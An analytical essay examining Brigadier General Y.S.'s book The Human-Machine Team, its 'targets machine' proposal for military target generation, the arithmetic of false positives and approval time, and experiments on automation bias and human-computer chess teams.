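# Brigadier General Y.S. on the human bottleneck and the "targets machine"

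## The book and its claim that people are the bottleneck

*The Human-Machine Team* (2021) is a book about artificial intelligence and national security by an Israeli intelligence officer who signed it Brigadier General Y.S. Most of it is about how armies and intelligence agencies should reorganise around machine learning, meaning software that finds patterns in large amounts of data and uses them to make predictions. The book has since drawn attention for a few pages in chapter 3, where Y.S. argues that people are too slow to find and approve targets in a war. Y.S. calls this the human bottleneck and proposes a "targets machine" that would suggest thousands of new targets.

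Y.S. wrote the book during a year of study at the National Defense University in Washington, where the US military teaches senior officers and officials alongside students from other countries. The introduction addresses leaders, high-ranking officers, managers, national security officials and anyone else who wants to understand AI. The newest works in the notes date from February 2019, so the argument is older than the publication date suggests. Y.S. sees five military uses for AI, the first of which is producing targets. The others are maintaining a live picture of the enemy, guarding borders, tailoring messages to influence particular audiences, and maintaining a live picture of one's own forces. Y.S. returns to targets in the plan of action in chapter 8, which recommends setting up new units to produce them from big data.

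In April 2024 The Guardian identified the author as Yossi Sariel, then the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. The Jerusalem Post explained that the book, on sale at Amazon, had left a digital trail to a private Google account in Sariel's name. Reporters on a separate investigation that month also said they had confirmed that the author was the unit's current commander; AllSides' *‘Lavender’* (2024) reproduces their opening paragraph. The Jerusalem Post's *Unit 8200 commander resigns* reports that Sariel took command in February 2021, the year the book came out. In September 2024 he announced his resignation and, according to Israel Hayom's *Unit 8200 commander announces resignation* (2024), admitted that he had failed to sound the alarm before the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023.

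Y.S. had spent twenty years in the Israeli military, mostly in intelligence, so his account of analysts who cannot keep up draws on firsthand knowledge and deserves some weight. That experience is much weaker support for his forecasts of what a machine would achieve. The idea of such a machine was not his alone. Grunberg's *Synergy* quotes a press article that likens the targets machine to one that Aviv Kochavi, the Israeli chief of staff, had described.

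### Rockets among civilians

Y.S. begins Chapter 3 by complaining that Israel won clear victories in 1956 and 1967, but that its wars and operations over the last twenty years have left a feeling of *hachmatza*, Hebrew for a missed opportunity. The Winograd Commission, the government's inquiry into the 2006 war in Lebanon, argued that the army had missed a chance to defeat Hezbollah, and fifteen years of operations in Gaza had settled nothing either.

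Y.S.'s main example is Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement that Iran supports. He says it has more than 100,000 rockets, which are gaining the abilities of guided missiles, and keeps its rockets and fighters inside towns and villages. In 2006 it fired over 4,000 rockets into Israel in 33 days, or about 120 a day. Y.S. expects it to fire thousands a day in the next war and to aim guided missiles at strategic sites in central Israel. In his scenario for 2035, Hezbollah has 200,000 rockets, more than 1,000 AI drones and a command system that runs on AI.

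Israel therefore has to find tens of thousands of launchers in and among people's homes. Y.S. concedes that it can hardly hit one without killing or injuring civilians. An army facing these rockets has strong reason to strike at once, but also reason to wait because families live next to the launchers. A note to chapter 8, citing a 2014 article by Kochavi and Eran Ortal, describes the same difficulty for soldiers, who are no longer helped much by being told roughly where the enemy is when it hides and keeps disappearing.

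### Targets in context

Y.S. first distinguishes an ordinary target from a target in context. An ordinary target is a place on a map that somebody has linked to the enemy. A target in context also includes the place's current state, meaning whether fighters are present and whether the army could attack at that moment without harming civilians. For example, a garage with a launcher in it may have a crew inside at one hour and children outside at another. Y.S.'s phrase for this is "the right targets at the right time".

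Y.S. wants to know at every moment whether a launcher is "manned" or "unmanned", but he does not say in chapter 3 which of the two should be struck. An officer who wants to kill fighters would strike while the launcher is manned, whereas one who wants only to destroy equipment would wait until it is unmanned.

A note to the same chapter defines two more terms. The "intelligence factory" is the ability to use data to manufacture more and more targets. The "fire factory" is the ability to attack them at the right time and with the right kind of weapon ("fire" covers everything that strikes from a distance, such as aircraft, missiles and artillery). Y.S. says armed forces have been trying for decades to connect the two. The word "right" appears only in the definition of the fire factory. The definition of the intelligence factory mentions only quantity, so a factory that rapidly produced wrong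 targets would still meet it.

### Why so many

Y.S. argues that armies need to produce targets in bulk. Striking from a distance used to support the troops on the ground, but over the last few decades, with better aircraft and guided weapons, it has become the main way to win. To win decisively, an army must leave the enemy worse off each day than the day before, so that the enemy wants to end the war quickly. This requires a daily supply of targets. But armies draw up most of their targets before a war, and so much changes once it starts that hitting a particular target at a particular moment becomes a special operation that takes a lot of resources. Y.S. concludes that an army needs tens of thousands of targets in context, so that it can hit more targets day after day, each at the moment it prefers.

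The argument here depends mostly on the claim about making the enemy's position worse every day, and Y.S. names no war in which it held. His own history fits the claim poorly, since by his account Israel's wars stopped ending in clear victories in roughly the same decades that long-range fire became the main effort. Y.S. thinks this happened because the army lacked a supply of timely targets. He may be right, but it could also be that an organisation like Hezbollah, which can count its own survival as a success, does not give in to bombardment at any rate of fire. The Hezbollah leader in Y.S.'s 2035 scenario wants a historic victory over Israel, so he seems unlikely to sue for peace when losses mount. Chapter 3 contains no evidence for choosing between these explanations.

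Y.S. also moves without comment from the enemy's position to a count of targets, though a higher count doesn't always mean a weaker enemy. An army that hits a hundred empty launch sites has a higher count than one that hits a single busy command post, but it may have done less damage. If commanders come to judge a day's fighting by the count, they will favor easy targets over important ones.

### Why more analysts would not be enough

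Y.S. reckons that people could produce 80,000 targets before a war only if thousands of investigators worked on it for years. The targets would also go out of date. A few weeks or months after an investigator has identified a target, the military can no longer know whether it is still relevant, and many of the original targets will have changed the moment the war begins. During the war, he says, people cannot produce enough targets each day, however many of them work on it.

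Taken literally, that last claim is too strong. A rough calculation with his own quantities shows that the number of people does matter. If "thousands" of investigators means 2,000 and "years" means two, then 80,000 targets take 4,000 person-years of work, which is 20 targets per person per year. At that pace, producing 1,500 new targets a day, the wartime figure Y.S. has in mind, would take about 27,000 people, more than any sensible army would assign.

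The delay implied by the same calculation is a better argument for Y.S., though. At twenty targets a year, one person spends about eighteen days on each. In a war as long as the one in 2006, a target begun on the first day would be ready when the war was more than half over, and the launcher may have moved by then. Hiring more people increases the number of targets in preparation but does not make any one of them ready sooner. On this reading, people's main limitation is how long they take per target, which would be a problem even for an army that wanted only a few hundred targets.

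Y.S. runs together the problem of stale targets and the need for many targets. Because targets go stale, an army has to keep checking them, but it could do that with a short list that analysts keep up to date, rather than a list of 80,000. Only the theory of victory, which requires more hits each day, is a reason to have so many. A reader can therefore accept everything Y.S. says about stale targets and still reject mass-producing them.

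### Four bottlenecks

Y.S. names four obstacles: locating new targets, approving them, processing a great amount of data, and connecting intelligence to fire. The book is known for the phrase "human bottleneck", but he uses the word "human" only for locating and approving targets. The four obstacles have different causes, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

Locating targets is slow because of how analysts work. According to Chapter 3, intelligence officers got used to reading hundreds and thousands of items, most of which contribute nothing, in the hope of finding one piece of a puzzle, and then looking elsewhere for a second piece that fits it.

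The way organisations store their data hinders processing as much as people's reading speed does. Traditionally, separate specialists handle intercepted communications and aerial images, and an analyst combines the results at the end. In chapter 4 Y.S. adds that the air force, the army, the navy and the intelligence agencies tend to run separate networks, and that secrecy keeps much of their data out of the commercial clouds that private companies use. He thinks fixing only some of these problems may be worthless, because a question that requires several kinds of data can go unanswered if just one is missing.

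Connecting intelligence to fire depends on who controls the data and the weapons, and Chapter 4 describes a monopoly on each. Intelligence organisations hold the data and are reluctant to share it, partly because they fear that others will misuse it or expose a source. Other organisations hold the weapons, some of which belong to the air force alone. An officer in the field may have neither. Y.S. recognises that machine learning alone can't change this, and devotes much of the rest of the book to shared networks, new units and a culture of sharing.

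Y.S. gives only half a sentence to approval, the human decision that a suggested target may be attacked. He does not say who approves a target, how long it takes or how many approvals a staff can complete in a day. The omission is strange because speeding up the other three steps would put the most pressure on approval. Y.S. writes that a team of machines and investigators can "blast the bottleneck wide open", as though there were only one, but the machine he proposes bears mainly on locating and processing. If people still have to approve what it suggests, either suggestions will pile up awaiting approval or people will spend less time on each decision.

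### 80,000 targets and 1,500 a day

Y.S. has in mind 80,000 targets before a war and 1,500 new ones on each day of it. A 33-day war would add 49,500, for a total of nearly 130,000. He does not explain where the 80,000 or the 1,500 comes from, though the 80,000 is at least of the same order of magnitude as the tens of thousands of launchers he attributes to Hezbollah.

How much 1,500 new targets a day would achieve depends on how fast targets go stale, which Y.S. does not estimate. The army would gain 10,500 targets a week, about 13 per cent of the original list. If more than 13 per cent of the list goes stale each week, the stock of usable targets shrinks even if the army strikes none of them. This is one more reason why keeping old targets current matters at least as much as finding new ones.

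Y.S. promises that targets in context would lead to better-timed strikes, the least possible harm to civilians, and a shorter war through pressure on the enemy. Better timing follows almost by definition, provided the context is accurate. The promise about civilians also depends on commanders, because knowing that a family is at home protects the family only if a commander then holds back, and the plan puts commanders under pressure to hit more targets each day. If better timing halved the harm from an average strike but the number of strikes tripled, the total harm would rise by half. Y.S. could reply that a shorter war would more than make up for this, but that reply again depends on the theory of victory, the least supported part of the argument.

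Y.S. introduces the figures with the word "imagine", which he uses three times in a row: imagine the 80,000 and the 1,500, imagine constant knowledge of whether fighters are present, imagine striking with the least possible collateral damage. He is describing a future army, not reporting a result. But just before this, he states in the present tense and without qualification that people and machines together can produce targets on this scale, both before the fighting and on each day of it. He repeats this in chapter 8 as though it were established. He also uses large numbers loosely elsewhere. In the preface, he writes that 20,000 analysts would fail to spot one gunman in 20,000,000 years, and in chapter 3 he uses the same two numbers for both breaking the Enigma code and catching attackers who act alone.

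Writing about lone attackers in Israel, Y.S. says that a team of people and machines has helped to prevent tens of attacks every month. He gives no data for this, but he presents it as a result from experience, and he claims no such result for the targets machine.

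## The proposed machine and the part left to human judgment

Y.S. describes the targets machine in the first of three case studies in chapter 3. He writes for managers, without formulas, and compares the machine to Facebook's friend suggestions. Facebook uses data on some of a user's acquaintances to work out who the others may be. The targets machine would use the army's data on Lebanon and Hezbollah to suggest where rocket launchers may be hidden. The process has seven steps: gathering data, preparing it, choosing a model, training, evaluation, tuning and prediction.

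### From data to a suggested target

Data comes first, and Y.S. thinks it is the hardest part. He wants as much data as possible, and as varied as possible, including information on the battlefield and the population, images, cellular data, phone contacts and social media connections. Preparing the data means storing it so that a machine can access all of it and link one item to another. He says many machine-learning projects have failed because of problems with their data.

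His list covers the whole population, not just suspects. A machine needs data on ordinary houses to tell them from houses with launchers, so the proposal depends on watching more or less everyone. Y.S. is open about this. Earlier in chapter 3 he holds up Google as an example for intelligence agencies, because it presumes to know everything about everyone and has never asked him to put one group of people ahead of another.

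The model is, roughly, a rule for judging from data whether something is a target. It uses signs, which Y.S. calls features. A few may be strong signs from classified data, which tie a particular piece of information to a particular place on the map. He gives no example, but an intercepted call about a launcher in a certain garage would presumably count. The rest, hundreds or even thousands, are weak signs. His examples are being in a WhatsApp group with a Hezbollah member, getting a new cellphone every few months, and changing address frequently.

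Y.S. recommends combining a few strong signs with many weak ones. This is sensible, since most launchers will probably have no strong sign, and weak signs can make up for that if enough of them agree. But the weak signs have to be fairly independent of each other. Someone who is short of money may change both phones and addresses often, in which case the two signs together provide little more evidence than either does alone.

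He would then check the model against a "control group" of targets that the army knows for certain to exist. This check would show whether the machine can find targets people have already found, but not whether it can find launchers that Hezbollah hides in ways nobody has discovered, which are the ones the army most needs help with. Y.S. also doesn't mention a comparison group of places known to be harmless. Without one, a machine that flagged every house in southern Lebanon would pass, because it would have flagged all the known targets.

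He compares training to a runner practising a new style again and again. The team runs the model on the data, sees which signs work and makes small corrections, for instance if the model makes mistakes because it relies too heavily on patterns in pictures. Evaluation means testing the model on data not used in training. If one sign proves stronger than the others, the team can give it more weight, which Y.S. calls tuning. He then goes straight on to using the machine. Before that, a careful team would test it once more on fresh data, because after the team has adjusted a model to suit one set of data, a good result on that set is weak evidence of how the model will perform on any other.

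The last step is prediction, which Y.S. defines as filling in missing information. He takes this definition from *Prediction Machines*, a 2018 book by the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb. Realising that a prediction need not be about the future was an "aha!" moment for him. For example, the machine can give its best guess about whether there is a launcher in the garage now.

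The machine's output is a guess about the present rather than the future, so people could often check it before a strike, for example by sending a drone to look or by asking a source. The case study doesn't include such a check.

### "Good enough"

On evaluation, Y.S. remarks that a model never fits perfectly and that "usually a 70% or 80% match is good enough". He does not say what is being matched. He might mean that the machine finds 70 or 80 of every 100 known targets and misses the rest, which is mainly a problem for the army. Or he might mean that 70 or 80 of every 100 suggestions are correct (the machine's precision). The other 20 or 30 would then point to the wrong place, mainly endangering the people who live there. He might also mean that the machine sorts 70 or 80 of every 100 places correctly into targets and non-targets. That would be a poor measure of how well it finds targets,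 since launchers are rare and a machine that never suggested anything would score higher.

Y.S. also doesn't make clear what the match is good enough for. On the most charitable reading, he is telling a team when a model is worth developing further, not when an officer may order a strike. The context supports this reading, since the passage is about whether the team has a good model at all. But after this step, the team only has to tune the model before the machine makes its first suggestions, and he sets no higher standard for those.

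Chapter 5 applies the same method to finding computer viruses. Much of the wording is identical, including the control group and the second-biggest worry, about patterns, but the percentages are missing. If a guess about a virus is wrong, somebody may lose a harmless file. Y.S. never discusses whether the method needs any changes before an army uses it to pick out homes.

### Places and people

Y.S. says the machine's purpose is to discover unknown places, above all the enemy's hiding places. Yet all three of his sample weak signs, which include belonging to a WhatsApp group and changing phones, describe people rather than places.

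In chapter 7 Y.S. explains that an organisation has to decide how its data on people and its data on places relate to each other, and that which comes first depends on the task. When targeting an enemy, one first marks a location and then looks at the people there, but when trying to stop a terrorist attack, one often starts with a person and then tries to locate them. By this rule the targets machine should start with places, and elsewhere in chapter 3 Y.S. does mention a suitable sign, which is new greenery planted in an area for no apparent reason. He also gives an example of a search that combines both kinds of data, for a person who spoke to someone in Iran, lives 100 metres from a suspicious place, was seen driving north in the past hour and did not sleep at home last night.

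He does not explain how the machine would get from a suspicious person to a launcher. The obvious link is the person's address. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a post on a blog about international law, describes this kind of link in Gospel, a later Israeli system, where interest in a man leads to interest in a place, which in Gaza would probably be his family's home. Using this link would require two guesses, that the man belongs to Hezbollah and that he keeps rockets at home. If each were right 80 per cent of the time, independently of the other, both would be right only 64 per cent of the time.

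Among the later Israeli systems, Gospel deals with fixed targets such as buildings, while Lavender helps to create profiles of human targets, according to Sylvia (2025). Sharma, writing in the *Journal of Defence Studies*, presents Lavender as the book's idea put into practice. Lavender fits the sample signs in the book better than the book's stated aim of finding launchers.

### What people are for

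Y.S. expects machines to take over some analysts' jobs almost entirely, such as translating intercepted conversations or studying aerial images. He denies that AI can replace a whole human being, and writes that machine learning acts as an assistant. A machine can get more out of big data than a person can, but it has no feelings or ethics, does not understand context and cannot think "out of the box". In chapter 1 he imagines a machine that offers options on whether to make peace or go to war, and says that people will still have to decide.

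These are much larger decisions, though, than approving one target out of 1,500 in a day, and he says less about targets. He writes in chapter 3 that people and machines can make many decisions together, that the team "helps monitor ethical issues", and that the results are therefore "mutual decisions" rather than "machine decisions".

The "therefore" doesn't seem to follow. By Y.S.'s own account the machine has no ethics, so people must monitor any ethical issues, but he doesn't say which people, what they would look for or whether they could stop a strike. The word "mutual" also leaves unclear who decides in the most important case, when the machine suggests a target and the officer has doubts. Judging from the rest of the book, Y.S. probably means the officer to decide, but he doesn't say so here.

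There is a similar problem with context. People are supposed to supply it because machines can't understand it, but the machine is meant to produce targets in context, and Y.S. wants it to determine for itself whether a target is manned. Perhaps he means two kinds of context, facts about who is present and an understanding of what those facts mean. A machine might report that six people are in a house, and an officer might realise that there is a wedding, but only with time to think and more information than a headcount. The case study includes no step for estimating harm to civilians, although his idea of a target in context includes avoiding such harm.

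### The lone attackers

People have a much clearer job in the second case study. Y.S. writes that in October 2015 Israel was going "from terror attack to terror attack", and many of the attackers acted alone. Such a person might decide only that morning to attack with a kitchen knife or the family car, so the intelligence agencies had no plot to uncover.

In the method Y.S. describes, people first set the limits of the search and give examples of what past attackers were like. People and machines then work out together what potential attackers have in common. The machine applies this to the data and identifies particular suspects. Finally, people check those suspects and decide how to act. Y.S. may have known this work first-hand, since the author's note at Managementboek, a Dutch bookseller, credits him with an Israel Defense Prize for an AI-based anti-terrorism project.

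The targets machine has no equivalent of that final check. Its case study ends when the machine suggests new places. Even the third case study, on using sensors and machine learning to guard a border, ends with a group of analysts who work with the machine and improve it every day. The omission may be an oversight, since Y.S. mentions the approval of targets some pages earlier. But he describes the human check only for suspects, whom the security services can watch or question and then leave alone, and not for targets, where a mistake can kill a family. The system used against lone attackers, even if it worked as well as he says, is also poor evidence for the targets machine, because it included people who checked every name.

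### A partner who objects

Y.S. bases his model for how people and machines should work together on *havruta* (Aramaic for "companionship"), the Jewish tradition of studying texts with a partner. In chapter 2 he illustrates the tradition with a story from the Talmud. Rabbi Yohanan, the head of a religious college, persuades a gang leader called Reish Lakish to become his study partner. After some years Reish Lakish dies, and the college's cleverest student takes his place. Soon Rabbi Yohanan wants to die as well. He explains that whenever he had a new idea, Reish Lakish gave him 24 reasons why it was wrong, which made them both think harder. The student gives him 24 reasons why he is right, so he learns nothing.

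A partner who always agrees is worthless, however clever. Y.S. seems to believe this about his own work too, since he says in the acknowledgments that the book's most important ideas came from disagreement.

If an army applied this to targets, the officer who approves them would have to play Reish Lakish and look for reasons why each suggestion might be wrong. For example, a man might change his phone often because he repairs phones for a living. To raise such objections, the officer has to know why the machine suggested the target, and Y.S. does not say that the machine would show what a suggestion was based on. It could perhaps do so in a sentence if there were a few strong signs, but if there were a thousand weak ones, there may be no reason that a person could understand, let alone dispute. The officer would then have little choice but to behave like the clever student or reject suggestions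 more or less at random.

The machine could look for objections instead, which would be useful. An officer would propose a target, and the machine would search the data for signs that the house is an ordinary house. Y.S. talks about people and machines "bouncing" ideas off each other, which leaves room for this, but his targets machine only suggests targets.

His other example of teamwork is chess. He claims that if Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost to a computer in 1997, had teamed up with that computer, the pair would never have lost again. But chess players find out at the end of each game whether their moves were any good, while an army that destroys a house may never learn whether there was a launcher inside. Y.S. includes no step for finding out, so neither partner could learn much from the other's mistakes. Sylvia lists a lack of assessment after strikes among the concerns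 about the later systems.

### The bottleneck that is also the safeguard

This creates a conflict at the centre of the proposal. Y.S. counts approval among the human bottlenecks he wants to open up, but it is also the only point at which somebody with ethics and an understanding of context would look at a particular target before the army attacks it. He wants people involved because machines lack judgment, but judgment takes time, and he also wants people to work quickly because they hold up the supply of targets.

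The two aims needn't always conflict. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, grants that machine learning could in theory make analysts much more accurate by combining several reports into one thorough picture of a target. An officer with such a file might decide both faster and better. An army could also assign more officers to approve targets. This would help more than hiring extra people to find them, because reviewing a finished file should take far less time than putting one together. Opinio Juris similarly says that the suggestions could be a useful starting point if enough analysts studied each one.

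Both remedies require more people, however, and Y.S. wants to reduce the number needed. Without the extra people, officers would have to hurry, and RUSI names the pressure to approve many targets as one likely reason for the shallow checks that reporters have described in Gaza.

The plan of action makes this worse in a way that Y.S. doesn't seem to notice. In chapter 8 he says that intelligence officers trust a piece of information much more when a different piece supports it, and then predicts that machines can take over more than half of this cross-checking within a few years. If the army uses the same data, or the same kind of model, to suggest a target and to confirm it, the officer sees two indications where there is only one. In chapter 7 he urges every organisation to try to double the number of functions it automates each year. He offers this as a metaphor, but if an organisation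 with 100 functions followed it literally, starting with one automated function, it would have none left for people after seven years. He doesn't exempt approval from this.

### The objections Y.S. raises himself

Y.S. sees several of the difficulties. He writes that machine learning needs thousands of past cases, but each war is a singular event. In chapter 4 he adds that everything changes during a war, that the enemy will behave differently, and that nobody can prepare data that doesn't exist yet.

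In chapter 3 he replies that the war is singular but "the data is not singular", so an army should build its models from the data and not from the characteristics of earlier wars. This is partly convincing, because Hezbollah hides launchers in peacetime too, and years of images and phone records could help to find them before the first shot. The reply is much weaker for the 1,500 new targets a day, which the machine has to find after everyone's behavior has changed. A machine trained on peacetime data might learn that frequent changes of address are a faint sign of a man with something to hide, but once the bombing starts, the same sign fits every family that has fled its home.

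He also notes that enemies will try to confuse the machine and stop it from learning. He responds by warning that security organisations may let such differences from civilian life put them off AI. He is answering hesitant colleagues, and he does not propose a way to deal with deception here, such as regular tests with false data. He does understand the problem, since his chapter on viruses describes attackers who alter a virus slightly after each discovery and use it again. Hezbollah could likewise change its habits slightly whenever they are discovered, and it could also plant signs of its presence in places where it has nothing. If such a decoy worked, the people living there would suffer.

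Y.S. raises the most serious objection at the very end of chapter 4. He asks whether "we" are going to take human lives based on AI, and whether an army will attack a target with people in it just because machine learning decided that the time and place were right. He ends the chapter there and does not answer directly in the rest of the book. In chapter 5 he mentions a machine that attacks "for its own reasons", but only in a distant future that he doubts will come. In chapter 6 he lists a system of laws and ethics as one step in the American plan for AI, and worries mainly about the loss of freedom and about China and Russia signing rules that they would then ignore. None of the five improvements he suggests to that plan concerns law or ethics. In his own plan, in chapters 7 to 9, he calls for new units to produce targets but does not say how anyone would approve the targets. In a note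 in chapter 3, he refers readers who wonder whether autonomous weapons can be safe to *Army of None*, a 2018 book by the defence analyst Paul Scharre, but does not report what Scharre concludes.

The earlier phrase about mutual decisions comes closest to an answer. It rules out a machine that strikes without any human involvement, but it still allows an officer to approve a strike knowing only that the machine suggested it. That officer would be taking lives on the machine's recommendation alone, which is what Y.S. asks about.

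## What arithmetic and experiments say about the proposal

An army can strike only as many new targets as it can find, approve and attack, so the slowest of these three steps sets the daily total. Suppose a machine suggests 1,500 targets a day, officers can approve 400 and the air force can strike 600. The army then strikes 400. If the machine suggested 3,000, the army would still strike 400, and the pile of unread suggestions would grow by 2,600 a day instead of 1,100.

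### How many approvals fit into a day

The number of people needed to approve 1,500 new targets a day depends on how long each approval takes. At 20 seconds per target, a time reporters have described in Gaza, one person can approve all 1,500 in 8.3 hours. At ten minutes each, the work takes 250 hours, or about 31 people on eight-hour shifts. At an hour each, it takes about 188 people.

A large army could find 188 officers. Finding that many targets by hand would take about 27,000 people, so the machine would still save a lot of work. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives a real example of such savings. Twenty people using Maven, an American AI system that helps to identify targets, performed about as well as a targeting cell from the Iraq war that needed over 2,000 support staff. An army that saved that many people could move some of them to approval.

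If an army produces more targets without adding reviewers, it has to shorten each review or let a machine do part of it. Reviews can become shallower without anyone ordering it. If 31 officers have ten minutes for each target and the machine starts suggesting twice as many targets, they have five minutes for each.

Targets in context need even more time, because an approval given in the morning may no longer hold in the evening. If every target needs a second look just before the attack, the review hours double. The same 31 officers could review the 80,000 pre-war targets in about 54 days at ten minutes each. They could manage that in peacetime, but couldn't repeat it once the war had changed the facts about those targets.

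### What an 80 per cent match would mean

The remark that a 70 or 80 per cent match is usually good enough could mean several things, and the number of mistakes depends heavily on which meaning is intended. The figures here are illustrations, not estimates of how any real system performs.

If the 80 per cent is the machine's precision, 300 of the 1,500 daily suggestions are wrong, or 9,900 over a 33-day war. At 70 per cent, 450 a day are wrong.

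The result is much worse if the 80 per cent describes sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of real launcher sites that the machine flags, and specificity is the share of harmless sites that it correctly leaves alone. Suppose that both are 80 per cent and that 2,000 of 100,000 sites hold a launcher. The machine flags 1,600 of the launcher sites, but it also flags a fifth of the 98,000 harmless ones, which is 19,600. So:

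precision = 1,600 ÷ (1,600 + 19,600) = 7.5 per cent

Only 1,600 of the 21,200 flagged sites, or about 7.5 per cent, are launcher sites. Just 2 per cent of all the sites are launcher sites, so there are 49 harmless sites for each one, and even a modest error rate among the harmless sites produces a huge number of false alarms. The machine still does better than picking sites at random, which would be right 2 per cent of the time. Its list would be a decent guide to where to send a drone for a closer look, but a terrible way to choose places to bomb.

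A higher base rate would raise the machine's precision. Y.S. speaks of tens of thousands of launchers, and if 20,000 of the 100,000 sites held one, half the sites the machine flagged would hold a launcher. But an army can't know the base rate in advance when the enemy is hiding the launchers, so it can't work out the precision from sensitivity and specificity alone. The base rate also falls as the army destroys launchers. Once it has destroyed half of the original 2,000 and crossed those sites off, the machine's precision on the remaining sites is only 3.9 per cent.

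More evidence can raise precision a lot if the checks are independent, meaning that they don't tend to go wrong in the same cases. Suppose the army keeps only the sites that pass several such checks, each with 80 per cent sensitivity and specificity. The odds that a site has a launcher start at 1 to 49, and each check it passes multiplies them by four (0.8 divided by 0.2).

| Checks passed | Sites still flagged | Sites with a launcher | Precision | Launchers missed |
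|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21,200 | 1,600 | 7.5% | 400 |
| 2 | 5,200 | 1,280 | 24.6% | 720 |
| 3 | 1,808 | 1,024 | 56.6% | 976 |
| 4 | 976 | 819 | 83.9% | 1,181 |

Raising precision above 80 per cent takes four checks, and by then the army has missed more than half of the launchers. Real checks would also overlap, so they would raise precision by less.

The army could instead use a stricter threshold, so that the machine flags a site only when the signs are stronger. If this raised specificity to 99 per cent and cut sensitivity to 50 per cent, the machine would flag 1,000 launcher sites and 980 harmless ones. Its precision would be about 50 per cent, and it would miss 1,000 launchers. To reach 80 per cent precision while still missing only 400 launchers, the machine would need a specificity of 99.6 per cent. With the same data and model, reducing the number of wrong targets also reduces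 the total number of targets, so commanders who want a high daily count have a reason to keep the threshold low.

Officers can act as an additional check, but at ten minutes a file, reviewing the original 21,200 suggestions would take them over two hours for each real launcher on the list. They would also have to recognise which suggestions were wrong.

### Whether people catch the mistakes

The closest experiment to this job is the one Kahn and colleagues ran in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets had to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings, wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, they judged ten aircraft with a time limit of seven or ten seconds, and the aircraft was often partly hidden. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.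 The researchers made the recommendation right or wrong at random. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public, all aged 25 or under and with some university education, who did the same task in 2022.

In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public did so in 9.0 per cent. These figures understate how often people accepted wrong advice, because they include trials in which the AI was right. For trials with wrong advice only, the researchers' statistical model gives rates of 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

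At the cadets' rate, officers would let through about 25 of 300 wrong targets a day, and at the public's rate about 55. That is fairly encouraging for Y.S., but the real number could easily be higher. The participants had committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas an officer using the targets machine would start from its suggestion. They also had the evidence in front of them, which an officer faced with a thousand weak signs would not. But officers might have minutes rather than seconds, and would have much more reason to be careful than students earning a little course credit.

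Kahn and colleagues think that military education and training with AI may explain why the cadets did better. But the cadets were also much better at the task itself. They got 77 per cent right in practice, against 52 per cent for the public, which is about what guessing would achieve. People who can't do a task have good reason to take advice. The cadets still did better after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but the two surveys were three years apart and the public sample came from nine countries, so other explanations are possible.

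The cadets also changed their answers more often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested (8.5 per cent of cases) than when they described it as still in testing (4.6 per cent). Trusting a better-tested adviser more is sensible if the description is true, but in the experiment the description had no bearing on whether the advice was right. An army that oversold its machine could therefore make even well-trained officers less careful.

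People can also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups did so in about 45 per cent of trials, but this probably overstates their distrust. The AI was right in only about half of the trials, so the figure would mean that people rejected correct advice about nine times in ten. Many of them had presumably already given the right answer and had no reason to switch. A more persuasive, real-life example is the American warship USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By the researchers' account, its crew had overruled a combat system that correctly identified the plane as civilian.

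The public sample came from an earlier experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, described in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). It found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, while people who knew a little relied on it too much. This over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introductory course might therefore make some officers worse at this job.

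Making the machine more accurate may not solve the problem either. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more errors of this kind when the automation is consistently very accurate. An officer who reviews a target every ten minutes sees 48 in a shift. If the machine's precision is 80 per cent, about ten of those are wrong, so the officer is regularly reminded to check. If it is 99 per cent, the officer sees a wrong target about once every two days and may well have stopped checking by then. Across the whole staff, the machine still suggests 15 wrong targets a day.

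The experiment also didn't test whether people notice information missing from a machine's output. This matters for approval, because an officer who sees no warning about civilians may assume that no civilians are present.

Some of this is fixable. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) looks at incidents with Tesla cars, airliners and military air defences, and recommends better training, design and procedures. As in the experiment, officers could look at the evidence and record their own judgment before they see the machine's. This would probably help, but it would also use up much of the time the machine was supposed to save.

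### Kasparov and the computer

Y.S. expects a team to do more than catch errors. He says Kasparov and the computer that beat him would have been unbeatable together.

Kasparov tried something similar in 1998. He played a match with a computer's help against Veselin Topalov, who had the same help, and they tied 3–3. Kasparov used a commercial program rather than the machine that had beaten him, so the result doesn't refute Y.S., but one wouldn't expect a tie from an unbeatable combination.

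The best evidence for the claim comes from "freestyle" chess, in which players may use computers as much as they like. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, a page at the University at Buffalo, counts eight tournaments in the largest series, between 2005 and 2008. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024) reports that the human-machine teams in these tournaments outperformed the best people and the best machines of the time. Players said they had learned where they were better than their program, even though it was stronger overall, which is very close to what Y.S. has in mind.

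It didn't last. In 2017 a computer playing alone won a freestyle tournament, and the best human-machine team came third. Later that year AlphaZero, a program based on a neural network, played 100 games against Stockfish, the leading conventional program, winning 28 and losing none. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026) reports that neural networks then made free chess programs much stronger. Players had sometimes doubted a program's judgment, but now they could treat its move as the best one and concentrate on understanding why.

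Correspondence chess, in which players have days or weeks for each move and may normally use programs, shows how little room this leaves. Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, recalls beating the Russian champion in 2017 with an idea that the programs of the day had missed. When he won the world championship in 2022, he had only two more wins than losses, and one of those wins came from a clerical error. He writes that strong tournaments now regularly end without a win. The next world championship, which finished in 2025, had ten joint winners.

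Y.S. was nearly right that such a team would stop losing, but the main reason was that the computer had stopped losing. These tournaments pit teams against each other rather than against computers alone, so they don't prove that people add nothing. Edwards still sees some hope for people in slow manoeuvring in blocked positions.

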